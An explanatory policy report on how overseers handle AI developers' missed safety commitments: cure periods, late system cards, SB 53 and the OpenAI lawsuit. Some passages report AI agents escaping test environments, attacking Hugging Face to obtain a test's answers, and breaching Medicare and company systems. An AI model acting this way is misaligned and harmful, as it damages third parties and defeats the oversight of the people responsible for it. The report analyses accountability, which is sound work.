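# Cure periods and escalating responses when AI developers miss their safety commitments

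## What a missed safety commitment is and what a cure period does

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, many of them have promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, publish the results and report serious incidents. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since turned some of those promises into legal duties. Developers sometimes miss these commitments, which means that a promised or required evaluation, disclosure or safeguard is late, incomplete, absent or falsely reported. The regulator or the organisers of a voluntary scheme must then choose between penalising the failure at once and allowing time to correct it. One way to allow time is a cure period, which gives the developer a fixed time after notice of a violation to correct it and avoid or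 reduce the penalty.

### What developers promise

Most of the promises concern evaluations, safety frameworks, system cards and incident reports. An evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as give someone with an undergraduate science degree real help in making a biological weapon. A safety framework is a published document in which a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is published with a model and describes its safety test results and safeguards. An incident report is a developer's notice to an authority or the public that something has gone badly wrong, such as a model escaping the developer's control and causing injury.

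A company can miss only the commitments it has made, and these vary considerably between safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve cover safeguards on released models and some form of accountability. Only nine include conditions for halting a release, and only seven commit the company to testing hard enough to bring out a model's full capabilities. Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA had no timetable for evaluations, so none could be late with one under its own framework.

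Whether a developer has missed a commitment, and whether outsiders can tell, depends partly on the wording. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic promises to "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months", which outsiders can check. A Risk Report is Anthropic's account of the dangers of its deployed models and of whether their benefits justify those dangers. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. Outsiders cannot see when Anthropic makes that determination, so they cannot tell when the 30 days begin. The policy also includes a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Falling short of a roadmap goal is therefore not a missed commitment on the company's own terms, but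 hiding the shortfall would be, because Anthropic promises to report whether it met the goals.

Some statements are harder to classify. In the system card for a preview of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI wrote that it planned to publish an updated card when it made the models generally available. A strict reader would call this a commitment with general availability as its deadline, but because the verb is "plan", the company could fairly answer that it had stated an intention.

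### Who can enforce the promise

Safety duties come from four sources: a public pledge, a company's own framework, a framework that a statute requires the company to follow, and law that imposes the duty directly. The same words can have very different force depending on their source.

The best-known pledge is the set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, from countries including the United States and China, and METR counts four more since. The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains one dated promise: each company was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The rest describes what the companies will do and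 what their frameworks should contain:

- **Managing risk.** Companies assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how safeguards will keep risks below them, and lay down what happens if a model reaches one. In the extreme case they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all. They also keep investing in their ability to do all this.
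- **Accountability.** Companies adhere to those commitments and assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to do so.
- **Transparency.** Companies publish how they are implementing the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or would give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments, and explain what part outsiders play, if any, in checking that they keep to their frameworks.

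The signatories also affirmed good practices, including outside testing for severe threats, protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and public reporting of what models can and cannot do. The text names no one to decide whether a company has broken the pledge and sets no consequence if one has. Companies may also let their approaches "evolve" if they publish the change and their reasons. Signatories varied in how well they kept the promise that had a deadline.

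A newer pledge sets more dates. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary standards that include independent audits (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December, six of the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the 31st and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan, 2026). The dates make a failure easy to establish, since anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by New Year's Day, but the accord remains voluntary.

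A company enforces its own framework to some degree. At Anthropic, staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company commits to investigating promptly, taking corrective action if the report is substantiated, and updating its board every quarter. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were sound. The officer who receives the reports also makes judgment calls about what the policy means, but staff can choose another recipient, and a complaint about that officer can go to a board member.

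A developer can also rewrite its own framework. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, with a public log of changes. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework after a model neared the critical threshold for cyber capabilities. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an earlier revision already let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections, so long as overall risk did not rise. Relaxing a safeguard under such a clause would not be a missed commitment.

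A developer can rewrite its safety commitments without trying to evade them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the governance institute GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than keeping promises on paper that the company will not follow. It also raises the concern that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right, and together they explain why an overseer needs to know which version of a framework applied on the day of the alleged failure.

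Some statutes let the government enforce a developer's commitments. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can sue one that does not. New York's RAISE Act is largely the same in this respect, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The developer still writes its own framework and can amend it if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

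Anthropic uses separate documents to address statutory requirements that go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its transparency pages list a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the policy. Whether an attorney general could enforce the promise of a Risk Report every three to six months may therefore depend on which document counts as the company's framework under the statute and whether that document contains the promise.

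A company cannot amend a duty that legislators write themselves. In California and New York, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and may include the report in a system card. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Europe, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

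### A missing system card

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March without the system card due that day. Depending on where the duty comes from, the company may have broken a pledge, its own framework and a statute at once. An overseer who does not want to go straight to the maximum penalty can be lenient in several ways, which people often confuse. The dates below are invented.

| Form of leniency | How it would work here | Has the company broken the rule on 1 March? |
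|---|---|---|
| Grace period | The rule took effect on 1 January, and nobody faces a penalty for breaking it before 1 July. | Yes, but it pays nothing, whether or not anyone sends it a notice. |
| Deadline extension | The company asked in February for more time, and the overseer moved the due date to 15 March. | No. It breaks the rule only if the card is still missing after 15 March. |
| Cure period | The overseer sends a notice on 3 March. If the card is out by 17 March, the penalty falls away or shrinks. | Yes, and the correction affects the penalty, not the fact. |
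| Settlement | In May the two sides agree on terms, perhaps a payment and a promise about future cards, and the case ends. | Possibly. The agreement can leave the point undecided. |

A cure period starts with a notice of a particular violation, unlike a grace period, which is part of the rule and covers everyone. An extension changes the company's obligation. A settlement is a bargain, so its terms depend on how strong each side thinks its case is. A binding commitment is similar to a settlement. The company offers a promise to a regulator during an inquiry, and the promise then becomes legally enforceable.

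A cure is harder to distinguish from a deadline extension when a company oversees itself. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy ended. It said the delay had allowed better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. Anthropic had therefore granted itself a deadline extension after missing the deadline. A cure would have kept the interval at three months and required the next round to be on time. The extension may still have been good policy, since a rushed evaluation can underestimate a model's capabilities, but an outside overseer would have wanted to hear that argument before the deadline passed.

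### From notice to closure

Stripped of local variation, a cure procedure has five steps.

1. **Notice.** The overseer tells the developer which duty it appears to have broken, on what evidence, and what would count as putting it right. Somebody has to spot the failure first. Anyone can see that a system card is missing, while a skipped evaluation may be known only inside the company.
2. **Deadline.** The notice sets a date. For a card that exists in draft, a few days may do; if the tests behind it never took place, the developer needs longer.
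3. **Correction.** The developer publishes the card. For a more complicated failure it first submits a remediation plan, a written statement of the cause, the corrective steps, their dates and how completion will be checked.
4. **Verification.** Somebody other than the developer confirms that the correction is real. With a system card this means checking that the results are complete and that they describe the version people are using, since a card written for a preview may not fit the model that later goes on general release.
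5. **Closure or escalation.** If the correction holds, the overseer closes the case and notes it in the developer's compliance history, the record of its earlier failures and corrections. If not, the developer faces a penalty, closer scrutiny or an interim measure, meaning a temporary restriction such as a pause on release.

A procedure with only these steps would treat every missing card alike. In a graduated procedure, the time allowed and the consequences depend on how severe the failure is, how long it has persisted and what the developer has done before. A company that ran all its tests but published three days late, for the first time, might get only a short deadline. If its next two cards were also late, the overseer could shorten the deadline or withhold the chance to cure altogether. If the card was missing because nobody had tested the model for help with biological weapons, the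 overseer could impose an interim measure on the first day, whatever the company's record. Escalating review is oversight that becomes closer and more restrictive in stated steps as failures persist or grow more serious. Penalties under the New York statute depend on the developer's history in a simple way, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

Whether to offer a cure period at all is a difficult choice. A developer that can correct a failure without ruinous consequences has a reason to fix it quickly and admit it. Anthropic admitted its three-day delay when no AI statute exposed it to a fine for it, and a company facing a seven-figure penalty might have kept quiet. But a developer that knows it will always get a notice and two weeks to comply before any penalty can also plan around them. In the example above, it could release the model on 1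 March without a card, wait for the notice, publish on 17 March and pay nothing. It would have sold access for sixteen days while nobody outside the company could read the test results. If the tests showed a serious danger, users would have been exposed to it throughout that time, and publishing the card late would not undo that.

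## What has happened when AI developers missed commitments

The public record of missed safety commitments is short. Most cases involve frameworks or model cards that were late or omitted something the company had promised, and outsiders found most of the gaps by reading the companies' publications. None of the cases below is known to have led to a fine or a formal notice with a correction deadline. The most serious legal step so far was California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over a cyberattack by the company's own AI agents.

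### Late documents in 2025

The Seoul commitments set only one deadline, which required companies to publish a safety framework by the time the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled all of the commitment. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

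The "ten of sixteen" figure covers quite different failures. Mistral had no framework, xAI had a draft, and Meta had a full framework that the Midas Project judged incomplete. The group also found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Some frameworks had escape clauses. Meta promised certain security measures only as far as they were technically feasible and commercially practicable, and Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. A company could therefore meet the deadline with a document that committed it to rather little, and an overseer who checked only whether a framework existed would have considered the commitment met.

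Some signatories seem never to have published the safety framework they promised. Twenty companies had signed by the time METR compared twelve frameworks later in 2025, which suggests that about eight still had none. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), written by independent experts for policymakers, also counted twelve companies with frameworks that November and warned that implementation "can be mixed". No signatory is known to have faced any consequence beyond a poor grade from a watchdog.

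xAI went on to miss a date of its own. Its February draft applied only to unspecified future models, and the company said it would finish a revised version within three months, which made the document due on 10 May. The Midas Project pointed out a few days later that it had not appeared. xAI published the final framework on 20 August, 102 days late, having released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July. The criticism in May may have helped, but European law probably did more. The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, and xAI had just agreed to follow the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice, which calls for a framework.

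Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised the White House in 2023 to report on the safety evaluations of significant new models. Journalists and researchers noticed within days. Google answered that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. It published one on 16 April, 22 days after the release and before general availability, and critics complained that it lacked detail.

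In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The card had already been out for four months, so the letter cannot have prompted its release. The signatories' requests concerned the next model. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to commit to dates for its safety reports. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

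### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking that law by not following its own frameworks in four releases. OpenAI denies this, and neither a court nor the attorney general has publicly ruled on any of the four alleged violations.

The Midas Project made its first complaint in February, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. For such models, the framework called for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or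 hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. Its tests and internal experts indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The company conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model.

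That reading has some logic, since safeguards against a model pursuing its own goals matter less if the model cannot pursue any goal for long. But OpenAI published the clarification when it released the model, so outsiders could not question the rule before OpenAI applied it. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that the company's previous, less advanced model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, compared the documents and wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

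The September allegations rest on a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May. It sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the framework commits OpenAI to assess every new model in all four categories, place it in a tier from one to three in each, and apply that tier's mitigations.

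OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. None of the three system cards mentioned a tier or had a section corresponding to any of the four categories. When Forlini's article appeared on 14 September, the preview had been out for about eleven weeks or longer. The Midas Project counts each release as a violation.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements. This suggests that OpenAI could argue, though it has not said so explicitly, that it did the substance of the work under the Preparedness Framework. It did publish assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under that framework, and it rated Astra "critical" for cyber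 capability, the highest level.

The argument is weaker for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk, so it could not have supplied what the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* promised. It is also hard to argue that the newer document falls outside SB 53, because OpenAI's announcement described it as "focused on specific regulatory obligations" and listed SB 53 among them. Anthropic's two frameworks raise the same difficulty.

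Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers internally and left them out of the cards, or never assessed the models for loss of control. If the tiers exist, the company could correct the failure by publishing a few pages; otherwise it would first have to test models that people are already using. Three cards in a row without tiers suggest that the omission was deliberate, since someone would probably have noticed an oversight after the first. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules, and that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it."

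### California's lawsuit

The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over a separate matter. In July 2026 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The state says the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and said they had accessed five customer datasets. In a report on 26 August OpenAI acknowledged that the models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. It said it was building more isolated testing environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring.

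OpenAI may not have been required to report the incident to California. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, a Next Web article citing Politico, says the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The company has since asked the state for a stricter law.

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the state was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued on 16 November, 47 days after the subpoena.

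OpenAI made public promises about how it tests models. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company claimed to run its tests under strict control and constant oversight while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, staff missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. By OpenAI's account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

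The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, so a judgment may leave the Midas Project's claims about risk tiers undecided. Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the return of any money or profits OpenAI gained from them, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The suit shows that a state can sue over a misleading safety promise under ordinary consumer law when its AI statute may not cover the event.

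During the investigation, OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times in testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents. Bonta says OpenAI still refuses to give details of every incident it knows about. He says it answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has yet tested any of these claims.

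### The cases side by side

The table adds Anthropic's late evaluations of 2024 from the previous section, because they are the only late tests on the list.

| Case and due date | What was missing | Who raised it | Time until correction | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations, 2024 | Tests due within three months of the last round | Anthropic | 3 days | Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months |
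| Seoul frameworks, 10 February 2025 | A complete framework, at ten of 16 companies | The Midas Project | Varied; about eight of 20 signatories seem to have had none late in the year | Poor grades |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Model card | Journalists and researchers; later, 60 parliamentarians | 22 days | Criticism, and an open letter after the correction |
| xAI's final framework, 10 May 2025 | The framework | The Midas Project | 102 days | Criticism; xAI published soon after EU duties took effect |
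| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 (alleged) | Safeguards against misalignment | The Midas Project | No correction; OpenAI says it owed none | No public action |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, June to September 2026 (alleged) | Risk tiers in four categories | The Midas Project | None by 14 September | No public action on the tiers |
| OpenAI's tests of AI agents, July 2026 (alleged) | Promised control and monitoring | Hugging Face | OpenAI announced new safeguards by 26 August | Investigation, subpoena and lawsuit |

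In the disputes over documents, the two sides mostly agreed about what had happened but disagreed about whether the promise applied. Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly had no card, and the Astra card clearly had no tiers. Google said that an experimental release did not count yet, and OpenAI said that a high cyber rating triggered the safeguards only in combination with autonomy. No one was responsible for deciding what the promises meant, so each company decided for itself after the release. A formal notice would have helped settle the meaning, even without a fine, because the overseer has to name the duty and state what would satisfy it. If California had sent one after the GPT-5.6 preview in June, with two weeks to reply, OpenAI would have had to publish the tiers or explain their absence at about the time it released the full model.

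It is hard to tell what makes companies correct themselves. Google published its model card after three weeks of bad press, but it had said from the start that it would. An approaching legal duty is at least as plausible an explanation for xAI's correction as the complaints. Anthropic completed its overdue tests because they were already under way. No correction had followed the Midas Project's allegations about the tiers by the time they became public, but a company that believes it did nothing wrong, and may end up in court, has reasons not to add the missing pages quietly.

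Developers have faced legal consequences after harm to a third party, but no authority is known to have acted over a document that was merely late or incomplete. Based on this record, a developer deciding whether to delay a launch for an unfinished system card would have had little reason to fear legal consequences. However, SB 53 is less than a year old, and an undisclosed inquiry into the documents could be under way, since the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny one in February.

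The July 2026 essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* draws on a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted that developers would discard voluntary safety policies once these became inconvenient. Training runs cost billions of dollars, and the investors and computing providers who pay for them will not accept commitments that hold back returns. On this view, even a company that starts out caring about safety comes under pressure to behave like any other. The argument fits promises that are expensive to keep, such as a pause or a delayed launch. It explains the missing tiers less well, since OpenAI could have added a few pages to a system card with little effort, unless the assessments behind them were never made or would have been awkward to publish.

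### Scores for the whole industry

Watchdogs choose which failures to publicise, so individual cases are weak evidence of how companies perform in general. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, instead assessed all sixteen signatories against 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text of the commitments. The eight commitments, which companies made from 2023 onwards, include testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety.

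A company scored a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team discussed the rest, and attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and to uneven documentation.

The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple, which signed last, scored lowest, at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that joined two months later averaged 44.6%. The early signers had slightly longer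 to publish, but both groups had more than fifteen months. Wang and colleagues think a more likely explanation for the gap is that the early signers' business practices already suited the commitments.

Differences in scores between commitments are more informative than the overall ranking. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government, and only those two had tested for all the risks named in the commitments. Eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for example through bounties. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where eleven companies got zero and none got more than 66.7%. Wang and colleagues give the average there as both 17% and 22.9%. The lower figure must be the right one, because those scores cannot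 average more than about 21%.

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not that the company had broken it. The companies had promised to publish such evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. A company may protect its model weights well and have good reason not to disclose how. Some of the companies that scored zero hardly develop models and had few weights to protect. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Companies that make no audio or images got credit for watermarking them, and Meta got its point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

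The White House commitments also had few deadlines, unlike the cases in the table. Companies promised to act "immediately" but did not have to show by any particular date that they had done so. Under most of the commitments, therefore, no one could have notified a company that it was late. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show compliance, and suggest that companies might publish a report six months after signing on what they have done about each commitment. Such a report would give the commitments a due date.

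In July 2026, third-party reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The reviewers also graded developers on their safety practices. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

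The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. These sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. Legal deadlines seem effective at getting companies to publish frameworks, but not necessarily at strengthening the commitments in them.

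The institute is a campaigning organisation that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, and its letter grades reflect its reviewers' judgment of good practice. Its finding about pause commitments is easier to check, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework. A table of missed commitments leaves out promises that companies withdrew before they fell due, so it can stay short even as the commitments get weaker.

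### What the record cannot show

Seven entries, three of them OpenAI's, are too few to estimate a failure rate or rank companies. OpenAI may be prominent partly because it publishes a lot. That may explain both why it scored highest of the sixteen companies on the White House commitments and why it has attracted most of the 2026 allegations. Detailed frameworks and long system cards give critics more to compare, while a vague framework with no timetable gives them almost nothing. Overseers who counted public failures without allowing for this would penalise companies for being open.

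The recorded misses are also mostly missing documents, because a skipped test, or a weak one that missed a dangerous capability, usually leaves no public trace. The one late evaluation in the table is known because Anthropic disclosed it. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerned safeguards that outsiders could not inspect, so the Midas Project had to infer their absence from what OpenAI had not said. The misses that most damage safety may well be the least likely to appear in a table like this.

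Nobody outside the companies knows how often they catch and correct failures in private. Staff may routinely notice overdue evaluations and finish them before release, which would make the publicly known failures exceptions in a system that works tolerably well. The known failures may equally be a small sample of a much larger number. OpenAI's count of losses of control was more than 80, compared with the 27 it had disclosed, and the larger figure came out only because of a state investigation. This supports the second possibility, but only for one company and one kind of incident.

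These cases also cannot show whether a cure period would have helped. No company received a formal deadline for correction, so there is no case with a deadline to compare with the 22 days Google took or the 102 days xAI took. That evidence has to come from industries where regulators have been sending notices with such deadlines for decades.

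## Which failures can be corrected and which cannot

An overseer who learns of a missed commitment has to work out what kind of failure it is before setting a deadline. A deadline is of little use if nothing the developer can now do would make up for what happened. Six questions cover most of the ground:

1. Is it clear that the developer had this duty?
2. Is the thing it owed late, incomplete, absent or false?
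3. Are people already using the model?
4. Can later action restore what the failure took away?
5. Did the developer do it on purpose?
6. Did the developer report it, or did someone else find it?

A developer's intent and whether it reported the failure itself affect how far an overseer should trust it to correct the failure, but not whether the failure can be corrected. A Texas statute distinguishes curable from uncurable violations. Most other overseers would have to make that distinction themselves.

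### Whether there was a duty

Companies write their frameworks before they know how testing will go, and the wording often doesn't fit the testing well. In its October 2024 review, which disclosed the three-day delay, Anthropic also admitted that it had replaced the autonomy tests named in its policy with ones it thought better. On one reading of the policy, it should have amended the text first.

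Staff can also disagree about what their own company has promised. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some people at the company thought its security standard required protecting model weights even from skilled employees with authorised access. Others thought it required less.

Sometimes the facts that would trigger a duty are uncertain. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the company's "high" threshold for cybersecurity, but treated the model as though it had.

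When a duty is unclear, the overseer can state its reading in the notice and apply it from then on, without penalising a reasonable misunderstanding. But the developer wrote the commitment, and courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it. A similar presumption here would give companies a reason to fix their wording before a release. According to Nolan, the Midas Project made a similar argument about GPT-5.3-Codex, saying that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the launch. That seems fair when a company has had months to notice the problem, but less fair when the ambiguity only came to light during testing.

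### Late and incomplete documents

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer is liable if it fails to publish "a compliant document". A report that lacks a required part therefore counts as a failure, just as a missing report does, although the penalty depends on severity. Incident reports are easier to correct, because a developer that learns more after its first report may file an amended one.

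Publishing a late document fully corrects the failure if the work behind the document was done on time and nobody needed to act on the document in the meantime. Suppose a developer finishes its tests in February, releases the model on 1 March and posts the system card on 4 March. The tests informed the decision to release, and from 4 March readers have everything they should have had on 1 March.

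Warnings are different because they lose value over time. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first. By then the Australian authorities had lost a month in which they might have checked for damage and closed the security gap, and even a thorough report could not make up for that.

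### Tests that come after the release

A test before release gives a company the chance to hold the model back. If it runs the test a month after release instead, it may learn the same thing about the model, but people will already have had a month's access. Even if the result is reassuring, the company released the model without knowing it was safe. If the result is worrying, the company can act only from that day on. It may not be able to do even that if it has published the model's weights, because people will have made copies that it cannot recall.

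The missing test may also be impossible to run quickly. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A 30-day deadline for a missing biological test could therefore produce a test too shallow to settle anything, while a one-year deadline could produce a good study of a model that few people still use.

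Safeguards can partly make up for a missing test. In May 2025, Anthropic activated what it calls ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer adequately show that the risk was low. A developer that skips a test but applies the safeguards that the worst plausible result would have required has still broken its promise, though it exposes people to much less danger. After a skipped test, an overseer should probably ask for those safeguards first and the test second.

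Weak tests fall between the failures that can be corrected and those that cannot. In a 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. A developer can correct this failure by rerunning the test properly. But if the new score is much higher, the developer based its release decision on a wrong score, and the overseer should treat the case like a skipped test.

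### False statements

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework and separately prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is doing so. A company that skips a test its framework requires and then announces that it ran the test has committed two violations. Running the test later does not undo the false announcement.

There are good reasons not to treat a false statement as cured once the developer corrects it. A hospital that bought access in March because the developer claimed to have finished its safety tests cannot go back and remake that decision with facts it learns in May. Overseers also depend on developers' own statements for nearly everything they cannot inspect. If a correction fully cured a false statement, a developer could lie and correct the record only if someone noticed.

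Honest mistakes need different treatment, and SB 53 exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. Prompt correction is some evidence of good faith. An overseer should therefore always seek the true statement as soon as possible and keep the false one on the developer's record.

Outsiders can rarely prove intent. SB 53 does not require intent for a developer to be liable for breaking its framework, but intent is relevant to severity. Signs of it include the same omission in several releases, or records showing that managers approved a launch knowing a test was unfinished. How the failure came to light is easier to establish. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A disclosure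 prompted by a reporter shows little about whether the company would have come forward by itself, so it should not earn the credit an overseer might give for self-reporting.

### Removing the promise instead of keeping it

SB 53 allows a developer to delete a commitment it cannot or does not want to keep. A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025) and sets no standard that the justification has to meet.

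SB 53 requires a company to comply with its framework at all times, and the 30 days run from a change to the framework itself. A developer that stops doing a promised test and rewrites the promise three weeks later has therefore been in breach for three weeks. The 30 days are easy to misread as time to update the framework after a change in practice. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), for example, says that the framework must be "updated within 30 days of any material change".

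Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, opposes using SB 53 as a model for federal law. It objects that a company can discard a commitment, even at the expense of public safety, "simply by publishing an updated policy". SB 53 lists ten matters that a framework must describe, but, as ARI points out, it does not require a company's commitments on them to be adequate.

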